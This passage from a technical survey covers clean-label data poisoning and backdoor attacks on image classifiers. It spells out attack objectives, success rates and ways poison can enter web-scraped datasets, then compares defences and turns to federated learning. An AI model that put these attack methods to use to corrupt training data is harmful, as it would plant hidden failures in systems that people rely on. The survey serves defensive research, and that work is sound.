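Huang, Geiping and colleagues (2020), in *MetaPoison*, found that it is enough to look two training steps ahead. Let θ be the current parameters of a substitute network, P the poisons, D the clean data and y* the label that the attacker wants for the target. Each update of the poisons then has three parts:

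θ₁ = θ − η∇L(D ∪ P, θ)
θ₂ = θ₁ − η∇L(D ∪ P, θ₁)
P ← P − γ∇ℓ(y*, f(t, θ₂))

The first two lines are ordinary training steps on data that include the poisons. The third calculates how the poisons' pixels affected the network's prediction for the target after those two steps, and changes the pixels to bring that prediction closer to y*. η and γ are the step sizes for the parameters and the pixels.

Poisons made against one network at one stage of training work only on that network at that stage. Huang and colleagues therefore used 24 networks, each at a different stage, and averaged the results. Between updates to the poisons, they trained each network a little further on clean data and restarted it from new random weights when it finished its training schedule, so the poisons had to work early and late in training and from many starting points.

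With 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, MetaPoison succeeded in 40–90% of attempts, depending on the architecture and the pair of classes. Feature collision never succeeded in Huang and colleagues' comparison. MetaPoison's success rate fell sharply between 1% and 0.1% poison, but it still sometimes worked at 0.01%, or five images. It also outperformed feature collision when the victim fine-tuned a trained network, reaching a 100% success rate with about 25 poisons in 50,000 images. In that setting, the poisons' features did not lie next to the target's, so a defence that looks for poisons close to their target could miss them.

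Huang and colleagues also uploaded poisoned data to Google Cloud AutoML, a commercial service that trains a model without revealing its architecture or settings. At a poisoning rate of 0.5%, the attack succeeded more than 15% of the time. Another experiment tested whether an attacker could prevent a model from assigning an image to its correct class, as someone might do by submitting altered photographs of themselves to a face-recognition system. The poisoned model misclassified the chosen bird in 100% of attempts and the chosen airplane in 95%. This required a poisoning rate of 10%, which in CIFAR-10 means altering every training image in the class.

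MetaPoison needed too much computation for large datasets, because each look-ahead involves clean data as well as poison, in many networks. Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, replaced the look-ahead with gradient matching. If an attacker could add the target to the training set with the wrong label, training would learn that label from the example's gradient. A clean-label attacker cannot add it, but can alter correctly labelled images until their combined gradient points in the same direction. The attack maximises

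cos( ∇ℓ(y*, f(t, θ)), Σⱼ ∇ℓ(yⱼ, f(pⱼ, θ)) )

Here yⱼ is the correct label of poison pⱼ, and both gradients are with respect to the parameters θ. The cosine is 1 when the gradients point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The attacker needs only one trained network and calculates gradients only for the poisons and the target.

Geiping and colleagues prove that if the gradient of the whole training set stays sufficiently aligned with the target's gradient, and the training steps are small enough, each step also lowers the loss for the wrong label on the target. The attack does not guarantee this alignment, because it matches the gradients at one set of parameters, while the victim's parameters change throughout training. The evidence that the gradients stay aligned comes from an experiment, in which the average alignment stayed positive throughout training in the poisoned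 network they measured.

On CIFAR-10, gradient matching succeeded 90% of the time with 1% of the training images poisoned, compared with 42.5% for MetaPoison on the same architecture. On ImageNet, which has over a million training images, it succeeded 80% of the time with 0.05% of the images poisoned and no pixel changed by more than 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. Making the poisons took less than four hours on one graphics processor, while Geiping and colleagues estimated that MetaPoison would have needed more than 500 days. The attack was less successful on Google's service, where, with 0.1% of ImageNet poisoned and larger pixel changes, the attacker's label was the model's top answer in one run out of five, though it was among the top five answers in every run.

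### Backdoors with correct labels

The attacks described so far are all targeted. BadNets planted a backdoor, but it relied on wrong labels. If an attacker pastes a sticker onto correctly labelled dogs, the network can recognise them by their ordinary features and is unlikely to learn to rely on the sticker.

The label-consistent backdoor, which Turner, Tsipras and Mądry proposed in 2018, makes those ordinary features unreliable. The attacker first changes each dog image, within a small limit per pixel, choosing the changes that most increase a substitute network's loss on the label "dog". The image still looks like a dog to a person but is hard for the network to classify. The attacker then adds the trigger. During training, the trigger is the easiest feature to associate with the label, so the network learns it, and the attacker can later get a fish classified as a dog by adding the same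 trigger. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2020), Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues re-ran one of the original setups with 500 poisoned images, 1% of CIFAR-10, and measured a success rate of 86%.

*Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* describes a method that keeps the trigger out of the training images, where an inspector might notice it. The attacker pastes the trigger onto, say, a picture of a stop sign, but never publishes that picture. The attacker then uses feature collision to make pictures of speed-limit signs whose features match those of the stop sign with the trigger. The model learns to associate those features with the label "speed limit" and only encounters the trigger after deployment. Schwarzschild and colleagues re-ran the attack with 800 poisons, 1.6% of CIFAR-10, and measured a success rate of 69%. The victim retrained only the last layer, so this attack had the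 same limitation as the original feature collision attack.

Sleeper Agent, which Souri and colleagues published in 2021, combined hidden triggers with gradient matching to attack networks trained from scratch. Narcissus, which Zeng and colleagues published in 2022, requires less knowledge of the training data, because the attacker needs examples of the target class but not of the victim's other classes. The attacker uses a substitute network to find a faint pattern that makes the network more confident in the target class, then adds the pattern to a few correctly labelled images of that class. The same pattern later serves as the trigger. Researchers still use these attacks to test defences. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) evaluates a new defence against Narcissus, feature collision, Bullseye Polytope and gradient matching.

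### How poison could reach a training set

Shafahi and colleagues suggested that an attacker could leave poisoned images on the web for a program to collect, or send emails to people in an organisation whose spam filter learns from their mail. Huang and colleagues added collaborative websites and malicious insiders as other possible routes.

A 2023 study by Carlini and colleagues found a more direct way to poison a dataset. Large image datasets such as LAION-400M and COYO-700M are lists of web addresses with captions, and users have to download the images themselves. Some of the listed domains have since expired. Anyone who buys one can put new images at the old addresses, and later users of the dataset will download those instead. According to Han and colleagues, the study showed that an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of either dataset this way.

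For LAION-400M, 0.01% is about 40,000 images. That is far more images than any attack described here used, but a lower rate than the 0.05% at which gradient matching succeeded on ImageNet. It is hard to say whether the number or the rate matters more. When Schwarzschild and colleagues kept the poisoning rate at 1% and varied the dataset size, success rates changed considerably but with no consistent trend. The domain study therefore shows that an attacker could have got images into the data, but not that a particular clean-label attack would have worked on a model trained on that data.

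The buyer of a domain can also do more than a clean-label attacker. The caption on the list stays the same, but the buyer can replace the image with one that doesn't match it, which amounts to a wrong label. Correctly captioned poison is useful mainly if the dataset's users remove mismatched pairs.

Carlini and colleagues recommended that datasets include a cryptographic hash of each image, a short code that changes if the file does. Anyone who downloads the dataset can then reject replaced images. The check also rejects harmless images that a website has since resized or compressed, so some usable data is lost. It cannot detect poison that was already at the address when someone compiled the list. The 0.01% figure reflects the domains that were for sale at the time of the study, and the share available to a buyer today may be higher or lower. Huang and colleagues recommended the simpler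 precaution of ensuring that no single source supplies a large fraction of the dataset or of any class.

### The 2021 benchmark

In a paper first released in 2020 and formally published in 2021, Schwarzschild and colleagues argued that high success rates were a poor measure of the real danger, because they depended heavily on how researchers had set up the tests. They reproduced the original setups of four attacks as faithfully as they could, with 100 trials each, and then changed one element at a time.

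Small changes to the experimental setup sharply reduced the attacks' success rates. Most image classifiers train on randomly cropped and flipped copies of their images, a practice called data augmentation, but the feature-collision and Convex Polytope experiments had left it out. When Schwarzschild and colleagues included it, feature collision's success rate fell from 92% to 51% and Convex Polytope's from 88% to 19%. The hidden-trigger backdoor's fell from 69% to 18% on ResNet-18, a more widely used architecture than the one in its original test. Feature collision worked only 7% of the time on horizontally flipped target images. That matters for an attacker who wants to hide a physical object, since a camera is unlikely to record exactly the image the attacker prepared for.

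They also criticised the choice of test cases. Success rates varied greatly between pairs of classes, but the feature-collision experiments had mostly used frogs and airplanes, and the Convex Polytope experiments only frogs and ships. In the transfer-learning tests, the retraining data overlapped with the data used to train the extractor, which is unusual in practice. Some of the poisons were not clean, including a feature-collision poison made from a cat image that was no longer recognisable.

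Schwarzschild and colleagues then built a benchmark with the same rules for every attack. They let the attacker poison 1% of the CIFAR-10 training data and change each pixel by at most 8 out of 255, and they chose the targets and base images at random. In the transfer tests, the victim retrains only the last layer, on data that was not used to train the feature extractor. The table compares the results with the earlier re-runs.

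| Attack | Re-run of original setup | Transfer, known network | Transfer, unknown network | From scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 92% | 22% | 7% | 1.3% |
| Convex Polytope | 88% | 33% | 7% | 0.7% |
| Bullseye Polytope | not run | 85% | 8.5% | 2.3% |
| Gradient matching | not run | not run | not run | 26% |
| Label-consistent backdoor | 86% | 5% | 6.5% | 1% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 69% | 10% | 9.5% | 2.7% |

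The objection holds for the older attacks. Even the label-consistent backdoor, which its inventors designed for training from scratch, almost never worked with the tighter pixel limit and the benchmark's networks.

Newer attacks answered part of the criticism about data augmentation and class pairs. Gradient matching is the clearest evidence that an attacker can plan for augmentation. In one experiment by Geiping and colleagues, the attack succeeded every time when the victim used no augmentation, but only 32.5% of the time when the victim cropped and flipped its images. The rate rose to 91.25% when the attacker applied similar random changes while making the poisons. MetaPoison also lost only some of its effectiveness under augmentation, even though Huang and colleagues had not prepared the poisons for it. Aghakhani and colleagues tested all 90 class pairs in CIFAR-10 and found an average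 success rate of 40.83%, compared with 47.25% for the pair that Zhu and colleagues had used.

Geiping and colleagues also ran the benchmark and reported averages of 30–41% for training from scratch, higher than the 26% in the table. Their lowest figure, 29.67%, came from a version of the attack that used a single substitute network. With 100 trials for each architecture, the gap between that and 26% could easily be chance. The higher figures came from versions that used several substitutes. All of these figures are well below the 90% that gradient matching reached in Geiping and colleagues' own CIFAR-10 test, where the attacker could change each pixel by twice as much and the victim used the architecture the attacker had prepared for.

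Unknown architectures remained the main obstacle. No attack in the table succeeded in more than 10% of trials in the transfer test with an unknown network. Gradient matching succeeded against VGG11, an older design, in 8% of trials when the attacker had prepared the poisons on ResNet-18. The rate rose to 35% when the attacker included VGG11 among the substitutes, but the architecture was then no longer unknown. An attacker who can guess the few architectures a victim is likely to use can prepare for all of them, though this takes more computation.

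Han and colleagues cite a study in which 48 professional annotators inspected poisons from 16 attacks. The annotators missed over 86% of the poisons that altered the image but left the label unchanged, which was close to chance.

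## 2019 to 2026: defences against clean-label poisoning and what each takes for granted

A human inspector judges a poisoned image by its pixels, but a filter can also use the image's feature vector, loss and gradient. A clean-label poisoned image matches its label but still has to change what the network learns, so it may look unusual by one of these other measures.

### The older filters

Loss filters rely on a poison's label conflicting with the model's prediction. Feature collision can leave that conflict in place, because the poisoned image is still labelled dog but has the features of a fish. With gradient matching, the conflict is a poor guide to which examples are poisoned. Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2022), in *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, tried dropping the examples with the highest loss or the lowest confidence during training. This removed many clean images without eliminating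 the poisons that made the attack work.

The distance filter discards the examples furthest from their class centre. *Deep k-NN Defense against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* applied it to feature vectors, where it found 509 of 510 Convex Polytope poisons but only 395 of 800 from feature collision. It also fails when poisons make up much of a class. Aghakhani and colleagues tested it on a fine-tuning set with 50 images per class. With five Bullseye Polytope poisons, discarding 10% of each class stopped the attack. With 25, discarding 40% of the data only lowered the success rate from 75% to 70%, because half the class was poison and the centre had moved. In the dogs-and-fish classifier, nine dogs averaging −2 and nine poisons at 1 have their centre at −0.5, so a poison is no further from it than a typical dog.

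Spectral signatures and activation clustering are designed to find groups of examples that share a trigger. Targeted poisons have no trigger, and each is made from a different image. Even so, Yang and colleagues found that the two filters reduced the success rate of gradient matching from 45% to 10% and 11%, while lowering clean accuracy by about two and four percentage points, respectively. *Friendly Noise against Adversarial Noise* (Liu, Yang and Mirzasoleiman, 2022) compared defences against the Sleeper Agent backdoor, which succeeded 83% of the time without a defence. Spectral signatures reduced this to 37%. Activation clustering reduced it to 15%, but clean accuracy fell from 92% to 72%, probably because the filter discarded a large share of the clean images.

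Neural Cleanse had no effect in the same comparison, where the attack succeeded 85% of the time. The defence searches for a small universal pattern, but a backdoor attacker can avoid leaving one, and targeted poisoning leaves none.

| Filter | Trace it looks for | What a clean-label attacker removes | What may remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | A label that conflicts with the model's answer | The conflict a person could see | A conflict in feature space, after feature collision |
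| Distance from class centre | A poison far from its class | Little, if poisons are few | Distance, until poisons shift the centre |
| Spectral signatures, activation clustering | A separate group within a class | The shared trigger, in targeted attacks | A partial separation in feature space |
| Neural Cleanse | A small pattern that works on every input | The whole trace, in targeted attacks | A pattern, in some backdoors |

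### A vote among neighbours

Deep k-NN, the 2019 paper's own proposal, relies on the conflict that feature collision leaves in feature space:

1. Calculate the feature vector of every training example.
2. Find the k nearest neighbours of each example.
3. Discard the example if its label differs from the most common label among those neighbours.

The defender needs no trusted images. On CIFAR-10, the filter found 799 of 800 feature-collision poisons while discarding 0.6% of the clean images, and all 510 Convex Polytope poisons while discarding 4.3%. Every set of poisons tested had fooled the undefended model, but none succeeded after filtering.

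Whether the filter catches the poisons depends on k. Suppose the dogs-and-fish classifier has nine honest training images of each animal, and the attacker adds four poisoned dog images with the value 1. The closest neighbours of each poison are the other three poisons, followed by the fish. With k = 5, the vote is three dogs to two fish, so the filter keeps all four poisons. With k = 9, the vote is three dogs to six fish, so it removes them.

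A very large k is also harmful. With k = 17, the neighbours of each unpoisoned fish are the other eight fish, the four poisons and five unpoisoned dogs, so every fish loses the vote by nine to eight. If the attacker adds ten poisons instead of four, no value of k works, because each poison has nine other poisons beside it and there are only nine fish to vote against them.

The paper's rule is to set k to more than twice the number of poisons. Since the defender does not know that number, the paper recommends a k between one and two times the size of a class. If classes differ in size, the defender first copies examples in the smaller ones until all classes are equally large. The defence therefore assumes that the poisons do not outnumber the honest examples of the target's class.

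Aghakhani and colleagues' results fit the rule. In a fine-tuning set of 500 images with five Bullseye Polytope poisons, the filter stopped every attack at k = 10. With ten poisons and k = 8, Bullseye Polytope still succeeded 31% of the time, compared with 3% for Convex Polytope. Bullseye Polytope's success rate fell almost to zero at k = 22, but the filter then discarded about 31 images, 21 of them clean. Most poisons passed the filter when they outnumbered the images in the target's class.

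The defence also assumes that the target belongs to one of the training classes. Aghakhani and colleagues used photographs of flowers as targets. CIFAR-10 has no flower class, so the poisons had no large group of correctly labelled neighbours to outvote them. At k = 50 the attack still succeeded 66% of the time. Stopping it required a k above 150, which discarded more than 70 images, 45 of them clean. The attacker did not know about the filter in any of these tests.

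Deep k-NN does little against gradient matching, an attack that need not put its poisons near the target in feature space. In a test by Yang and colleagues, the defence reduced the attack's success rate only from 25% to 21%. In a similar test by Liu and colleagues, where the attacker could change each pixel by up to 16 out of 255, the success rate stayed at 75%.

Han and colleagues could not reproduce the figure of over 99%, even on feature collision. In their tests, Deep k-NN found at most 115 of 500 poisons on average. They strictly limited the attacker's pixel changes, whereas the original test blended the target image into each poison. The original poisons therefore probably lay closer to the target in feature space, where Deep k-NN could catch them.

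### Mixing images and limiting gradients

A defender can also keep every image and change the training. Borgnia, Cherepanova and colleagues (2020), in *Strong Data Augmentation Sanitizes Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks Without an Accuracy Tradeoff*, tested methods that alter images much more than cropping and flipping do. Mixup blends two training images and their labels in the same proportions:

x̃ = λx₁ + (1 − λ)x₂ and ỹ = λy₁ + (1 − λ)y₂

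With mixup at λ = 0.6, the network trains on an image that is 60% dog and 40% fish, with a label mixed in the same proportions. CutMix pastes a rectangle from one image onto another and mixes the labels by area. Cutout blanks out a rectangle in an image. MaxUp makes several altered copies of an image and trains on the one with the highest loss.

All of these defences make it harder for the network to learn wrong answers in a small region around one image. They assume that the attacker's changes stop working once training has diluted or interrupted them.

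CutMix weakened a backdoor that mixup did not. Borgnia and colleagues pasted a small patch onto every training image of one class and left the labels unchanged. The backdoor worked every time after ordinary training or mixup, but only 36% of the time after CutMix. CutMix also raised clean accuracy from 85% to 94%, because the network could no longer rely on the patch to recognise the class. *DP-InstaHide* (2021) reports a larger drop in the backdoor's success rate in a similar test, from 98.3% to 14.1%. These results don't show that augmentation stops backdoors in general, since Sleeper Agent still succeeded 70% of the time against a strong-augmentation defence that Liu and colleagues tested.

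Borgnia and colleagues also ran gradient matching with 1% poison, once with ordinary poisons and once with adaptive ones, prepared on networks trained with the same defence. The table includes their results for gradient noise, a defence that came from privacy research.

| Training method | Success, ordinary attack | Success, adaptive attack | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cropping and flipping only | 90% | 90% | 92.08% |
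| Mixup, two images | 45% | 72% | 91.50% |
| Mixup, four images | 5% | 55% | 87.45% |
| CutMix | 75% | 60% | 91.62% |
| Cutout | 60% | 81.25% | 91.64% |
| MaxUp with cutout | 5% | 20% | 86.05% |
| Gradient noise, low | 77% | 86% | 91.33% |
| Gradient noise, high | 1% | 40% | 81.62% |

Borgnia and colleagues say that augmentation defends against poisoning without reducing accuracy. That holds for CutMix and two-image mixup, but an adaptive attacker still succeeded against them in 60–72% of runs. MaxUp reduced the adaptive attacker's success rate to 20% but lowered accuracy by six percentage points. CutMix did better against the adaptive attack than against the ordinary one, perhaps because the attacker cannot predict where the cut will fall, though with only 20 runs per test the difference may be chance.

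Gradient noise works on the training step itself. The defender shortens any example's gradient that exceeds a set length C, averages the gradients and adds random noise:

g = (1/m) · Σ gᵢ · min(1, C/‖gᵢ‖) + noise

Here gᵢ is the gradient of one of the m examples in the batch, so no example can contribute more than C/m to the average. In 2020, Hong and colleagues proposed this kind of gradient shaping as a general defence against poisoning. It assumes that poisons have larger gradients than clean examples, or gradients that point in a different direction. Gradient matching makes that assumption less reliable, because it spreads the attacker's influence over hundreds of poisons, none of which needs a very large gradient.

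In practice, the noise needed to stop the attack also keeps the network from learning well. In Yang and colleagues' longer training runs, the defence lowered the success rate of gradient matching from 45% to 2%, but clean accuracy fell from 95% to 81%. When Liu and colleagues tested the defence against Sleeper Agent, the attack succeeded 13% of the time and clean accuracy was 70%.

### Isolated gradients

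Yang and colleagues started from the observation that most poisons made for training from scratch are harmless. They tried different combinations of 500 gradient-matching poisons, and the smallest subset that still made the attack succeed contained only about 40, or 8%. In transfer learning with Bullseye Polytope, about 90% were effective. Their explanation is that a network trained from scratch has far more parameters to match, and small pixel changes can move only a few images' gradients close enough to the target's.

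An effective poison starts with the gradient of an ordinary image in its class and moves towards the gradient of the target during training. Since each starts from a different image, each follows its own path. Yang and colleagues found that effective poisons were far from honest examples and from one another after a few passes through the data, before the attack had taken hold. Their defence, EPIC, removes such isolated examples:

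1. Train on all the data for a warm-up period.
2. In each class, choose a set of representative examples, called medoids, so that every example has a gradient close to that of some medoid.
3. Assign each example to its nearest medoid, and delete any medoid that represents only itself.
4. Continue training for a few passes and repeat.

To save time, EPIC uses only the gradient with respect to the input of the last layer. The defender chooses the number of medoids, typically 10–30% of the data. With more medoids, more examples end up alone in their group, so the filter deletes more poisons but also more clean images.

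EPIC reduced the success rate of gradient matching from 45% to 2.3% with medoids at 10%, and clean accuracy fell from 94.95% to 92.50%. With medoids at 30%, the success rate was 0.7% and accuracy was 87.05%. In transfer learning, EPIC reduced Bullseye Polytope's success rate from 86% to 1% with no loss of accuracy. Sleeper Agent was harder to stop. It still succeeded 11.55% of the time after filtering, and clean accuracy was 88%.

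Adversarial poisoning, which Geiping and others proposed in 2021, was EPIC's closest competitor in the comparison. It adds freshly made poisons to the training batches so that the network learns to resist them. It gave a similar balance of security and accuracy, but training took about two hours, compared with 22 minutes for EPIC at the 10% setting and 15 minutes without a defence.

EPIC comes with a theorem that limits how far the training loss can depart from that of a model trained on all the data, provided that the deletions change the overall gradient only slightly. The theorem does not guarantee that the deleted examples include the poisons. For that, EPIC assumes that effective poisons are isolated. If four of them had nearly the same gradient, one could become the medoid for the other three, and EPIC would keep all four.

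Yang and colleagues acknowledge that an adaptive attacker would have to create such clusters. They argue that controlling the poisons' gradients throughout training would take too much computation and might weaken the attack. They leave the careful choice of starting images to future work. Their threat model includes attackers who know the defence, but they did not test poisons designed against it.

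Han and colleagues later found that, against gradient matching, EPIC deleted 19,405–20,174 of the 50,000 training images, which included fewer than 60 of the 500 poisons on average. Deleting the same number of images at random would have caught about 194. EPIC can miss many poisons and still work, because it is meant to remove only the effective ones, and Yang and colleagues found that harmless poisons sit in large groups with honest images. After filtering, the attack succeeded in only 5–10% of trials, but the defender lost about 40% of the training data.

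### Fragile perturbations

Liu and colleagues, the same three researchers in a different order, tried to make the effective poisons harmless without removing them. A poison's gradient matches the target's only because the attacker has tuned its pixels precisely, so a further change to those pixels may spoil the match. Random noise strong enough to do this can also damage honest images. They therefore search for noise n that changes each image x as much as possible without changing the model's prediction:

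minimise D(f(x + n), f(x)) − λ‖n‖₂ over n

D measures how far the predicted probabilities for the two images differ, and the second term rewards larger noise. The method limits the change to each pixel to 16 out of 255. The defender trains for five passes, calculates this "friendly noise" once for every image and keeps it fixed. At each later pass, the defender also adds fresh random noise. (Diffusion denoising, a certified defence, tries instead to clean the images before training.)

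The combined defence reduced the success rate of gradient matching with pixel changes of up to 16 from 75% to 0%, and clean accuracy fell from 93.5% to 91.5%. Training took 37 minutes, compared with four and a half hours for the strongest setting of adversarial poisoning. MetaPoison's success rate fell from 45% to 20%, and Sleeper Agent's from 83% to 22%.

Friendly noise may contribute little. When Liu and colleagues used only random noise, drawn evenly from a range twice as wide, the attack success rate was also 0% and clean accuracy was 91.61%, slightly higher than with friendly and random noise together. Other kinds of random noise gave clean accuracy about two points lower. These tests used 20 poisoned datasets, too few to tell the better variants apart.

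The defence was much weaker in transfer learning. Bullseye Polytope still succeeded 35% of the time and feature collision 30%. Clean accuracy fell from 92% to 79%, probably because a frozen feature extractor cannot adjust to noisy images. The defence also assumes that attackers make only small pixel changes. Liu and colleagues argue that a person or an automatic filter would easily spot larger ones.

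Unlike Yang and colleagues in their earlier paper, Liu and colleagues tested an adaptive attack. In one version, the attacker prepared Sleeper Agent poisons with random noise added. In another, the attacker also used friendly noise from earlier runs. Both versions raised the success rate against the defended model from 21.5% to about 31%. Liu and colleagues concluded that the adaptive attacks had failed because the difference was within the margin of error. But that margin was eight to nine percentage points either way, so the test cannot rule out a modest advantage. They did not report an equivalent test for gradient matching, the attack against which the defence had looked strongest.

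### Starting from verified examples

Some defences compare the training data with a base set of images that someone has verified as clean. Han and colleagues list methods that need between 100 and 10,000 such images for CIFAR-10. These images also have to be truly clean. In the 2023 paper that introduced Meta-Sift, Zeng and colleagues tested five of these defences and found that they failed when less than 1% of the base set was poisoned. One detector did worse than guessing when a single image out of 100 was poisoned.

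Meta-Sift tries to supply the base set automatically. It ranks the images in a poisoned dataset and selects a clean subset of the size the defender requests, 1,000 by default. The defender then has to pass this subset to another defence. The whole approach assumes that the top-ranked images are clean.

Han and colleagues instead used the ranking to discard the 1,000 lowest-ranked images, then trained on the rest. This removed at most 105 of 500 poisons on average, and gradient matching still succeeded 20–60% of the time. Clean accuracy fell by two to three points in transfer learning and by about six in training from scratch. These figures are weak evidence of how well Meta-Sift does its intended job, since a method can pick 1,000 clean images correctly without being able to find every poison.

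Han and colleagues' own method, SAGE (2026), also starts from verified examples but needs only 22 for CIFAR-10. It uses two clean images from each of the ten classes and two confirmed poisons from the class the attacker altered.

Training a classifier on 22 images would fail, because it would simply memorise them. SAGE instead trains a feature extractor on CIFAR-100, a separate collection with 100 classes. In each training step, the extractor has to identify some images by their similarity to others whose labels are known, so it learns to place similar images close together. The defender then freezes it and gives every image i in the poisoned dataset a score:

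ĝᵢ = Σⱼ exp(τ · sim(i, j)) · gⱼ / Σⱼ exp(τ · sim(i, j))

The sums run over the verified images j. The label gⱼ is 1 for a poison and 0 for a clean image, sim is the cosine similarity of two feature vectors, and τ determines how much more weight the closest matches get. SAGE removes the image if the score is at least 0.5.

Suppose τ is 10, and an image has a similarity of 0.9 to the two verified poisons, 0.7 to the two clean images in its own class and 0.4 to the other 18. Its score is 0.84, so SAGE removes it. If its similarity to the poisons is only 0.7, the score falls to 0.41 and the image stays. SAGE therefore catches a poison only if it resembles the known poisons more than it resembles clean images of its own class. SAGE assumes that the attacker's changes leave a common trace that an extractor trained on other data can detect.

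On CIFAR-10, Han and colleagues tested SAGE against feature collision, Bullseye Polytope and gradient matching, running each attack 20 times at each of three limits on pixel changes. After SAGE filtered the data, the first two attacks never succeeded, and gradient matching succeeded in at most one of the 20 trials per setting. Feature collision was a weak test because it succeeded in only 15–35% of trials without a defence. In every setting, SAGE found at least 480 of the 500 poisons on average. It removed 769–995 images in total, of which 35–51% were clean. Against gradient matching, it removed fewer than 900 images, while EPIC removed more than 19,000.

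Clean accuracy fell by 0.3–2 percentage points in transfer learning and by about five in training from scratch. The larger drop may not be due to filtering alone. In the gradient-matching test with the smallest pixel limit, deep k-NN removed only about 205 images and found 19 poisons, yet accuracy fell from 94.9% to 89.7% and attack success from 75% to 10%. Removing so few images should not have changed either figure that much. Another difference between the defended and undefended runs, perhaps in the training settings, may have lowered both, and could also explain part of SAGE's success against gradient matching. SAGE did find far more poisons, 482 of 500, and that count does not depend on training.

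SAGE did less well on Tiny ImageNet, a set of 100,000 images in 200 classes. It found only 126 of 250 Bullseye Polytope poisons and removed 61 clean images, though accuracy did not fall. The attack's success rate fell from 30% (six of 20 trials) to 10% (two of 20), a difference that could be largely due to chance. Han and colleagues suggest that the attack needs most of its poisons to remain in the training data.

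They also tested four clean-label backdoors on CIFAR-10. Narcissus's success rate fell from 91% to 13%. The other three came from Wicked Oddities, which selects the images that make the most effective poisons, and they still succeeded 27–46% of the time. Activation clustering reduced Narcissus's success rate to 4% but had almost no effect on the other three. The FLARE defence reduced all four rates to about 10% or less, but the resulting models classified only 46–55% of clean images correctly.

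SAGE's need for two confirmed poisons seriously limits its practical use. If 1% of a dataset is poison, an inspector who checks images at random and never makes a mistake has to examine about 200 to find two. The professional annotators in the study that Han and colleagues cite missed over 86% of such poisons, and at that rate an inspector would need to check more than 1,400. Forensic experts would presumably miss fewer, but they would take longer on each image. SAGE therefore seems best suited to a defender who has already discovered an attack and wants to find the rest of the poisons.

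SAGE's performance also depends on how the clean examples are chosen. When Han and colleagues picked them at random instead of taking two from each class, SAGE needed about five verified poisons to find most of the others, and it removed about 1,500–2,200 clean images. They did not test SAGE with a poison among the images verified as clean.

Han and colleagues did not test SAGE against adaptive attacks. They note that an attacker would not have the extractor's parameters or know which images the defender had verified. Not having the parameters may be only a small obstacle, since CIFAR-100 is public and training the extractor took them about 30 minutes. An attacker could train substitute extractors and look for poisons that evade all of them, much as Zhu and colleagues did to attack unknown networks. Han and colleagues consider making the poisons less similar to one another a more fundamental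 strategy. Two verified poisons would then be of little help in finding the rest, even if the attacker knew neither the extractor nor the verified images. Each poison might also be less effective, but nobody has yet measured that trade-off for SAGE.

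## 2016 to 2018: federated learning and the first robust ways of combining updates

SAGE, EPIC and the older filters all need access to the training examples, but in federated learning the examples stay with the clients. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* distinguishes two settings. In the cross-silo setting, 2 to 100 organisations, such as hospitals, train a model together, and each may take part in every round. In the cross-device setting, the clients are phones or other small devices, and the server picks 50 to 5,000 of them per round from a population of millions or billions. Each device will probably take part only once in training a model.

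### Why the older filters do not transfer

Loss filters, spectral signatures, activation clustering and deep k-NN need each example's loss or feature vector, and EPIC needs each example's gradient. In federated learning, the server sees only a client's update, which combines the gradients of all the client's examples. If a client has 500 photographs and one is poison, that photograph contributes about a five-hundredth of the single vector the server receives. The server could ask clients to filter their own data, but a malicious client can skip that step. Neural Cleanse can still be used because it examines only the finished model, but it misses the same attacks as before.

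The server could treat each update like a training example and discard those far from the centre, but honest updates also differ because the clients' data are non-IID. If one hospital treats mostly children and another mostly elderly people, their updates may be further from each other than an attacker's update is from either. A threshold strict enough to exclude the attacker would then also exclude an honest hospital.

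Most dataset filters, such as spectral signatures and activation clustering, also rely on the data staying the same, so that a poison removed once is gone. In federated learning, the attacker can try again in the next round, after seeing the new model. A bias too small for a filter to detect can add up over the 500 to 10,000 rounds that cross-device training typically takes. A cross-silo server can track each organisation's behaviour across rounds, but a cross-device server generally can't do this for its clients because it has no identifiers for them. An attacker with many phones can also be present in most rounds even if no phone ever returns. If the attacker controls 1% of the phones and the server picks 100 at random, about 63% of rounds include at least one malicious phone.

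Secure aggregation disables any filter that compares clients, because the server receives only the sum of their updates. If seven clients' updates for one parameter add up to −4.6, the server cannot tell whether five honest clients sent values near 1 and two attackers sent −5, or all seven sent about −0.66. Robust aggregation rules have the same problem, since they need to sort the updates or measure the distances between them. Inspecting updates requires keeping them separate, but the definition of federated learning in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* calls for combining them as early as possible so that the server learns little about any one client. In principle, the server could use secure aggregation within small groups of clients and compare the groups' sums. Making the groups smaller would reduce the number of honest updates each attacker could spoil, but it would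 also give each client less privacy.

### Poisoned data and manipulated updates

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) separate data poisoning from model poisoning in *SoK*, a benchmark of federated attacks and defences. A client that only poisons its data still runs the normal training program, which limits what the resulting update can look like. In model poisoning, the client can send any update. In sign flipping, one of the simplest attacks in the benchmark, it sends −λg instead of its honest gradient g. Hybrid attacks combine the two types of poisoning. In several federated backdoor attacks, for example, the client trains on poisoned data and then enlarges the update.

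Data poisoning requires less access than sending an arbitrary update, which requires control of the client's software. Someone can poison a phone's data by typing misleading messages into it. A rule that tolerates arbitrary updates from a given number of clients also covers poisoned data on those clients, but one designed only for poisoned data may not withstand arbitrary updates. However, *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) cites research suggesting that attackers can achieve much the same effect by poisoning data as by manipulating gradients.

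### Krum

Researchers in distributed computing had studied machines that fail in arbitrary ways since at least 1982, when Lamport and colleagues published on the "Byzantine generals". A standard solution is to have several machines repeat the same computation and agree on the result. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) explains why this does not suit distributed training. All the machines would need the same data, which defeats the purpose of dividing the work. If they only voted on an update, they could not check that anyone had computed it from real data. Blanchard and colleagues therefore looked for a better rule for combining updates.

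They first proved that no choice of weights can make averaging safe. If the server computes Σ λᵢVᵢ from updates V₁ to Vₙ, with no weight λᵢ equal to zero, a single attacker who knows the other updates can produce any result U by sending

Vₙ = (U − Σ λᵢVᵢ) / λₙ, where the sum runs over the other clients

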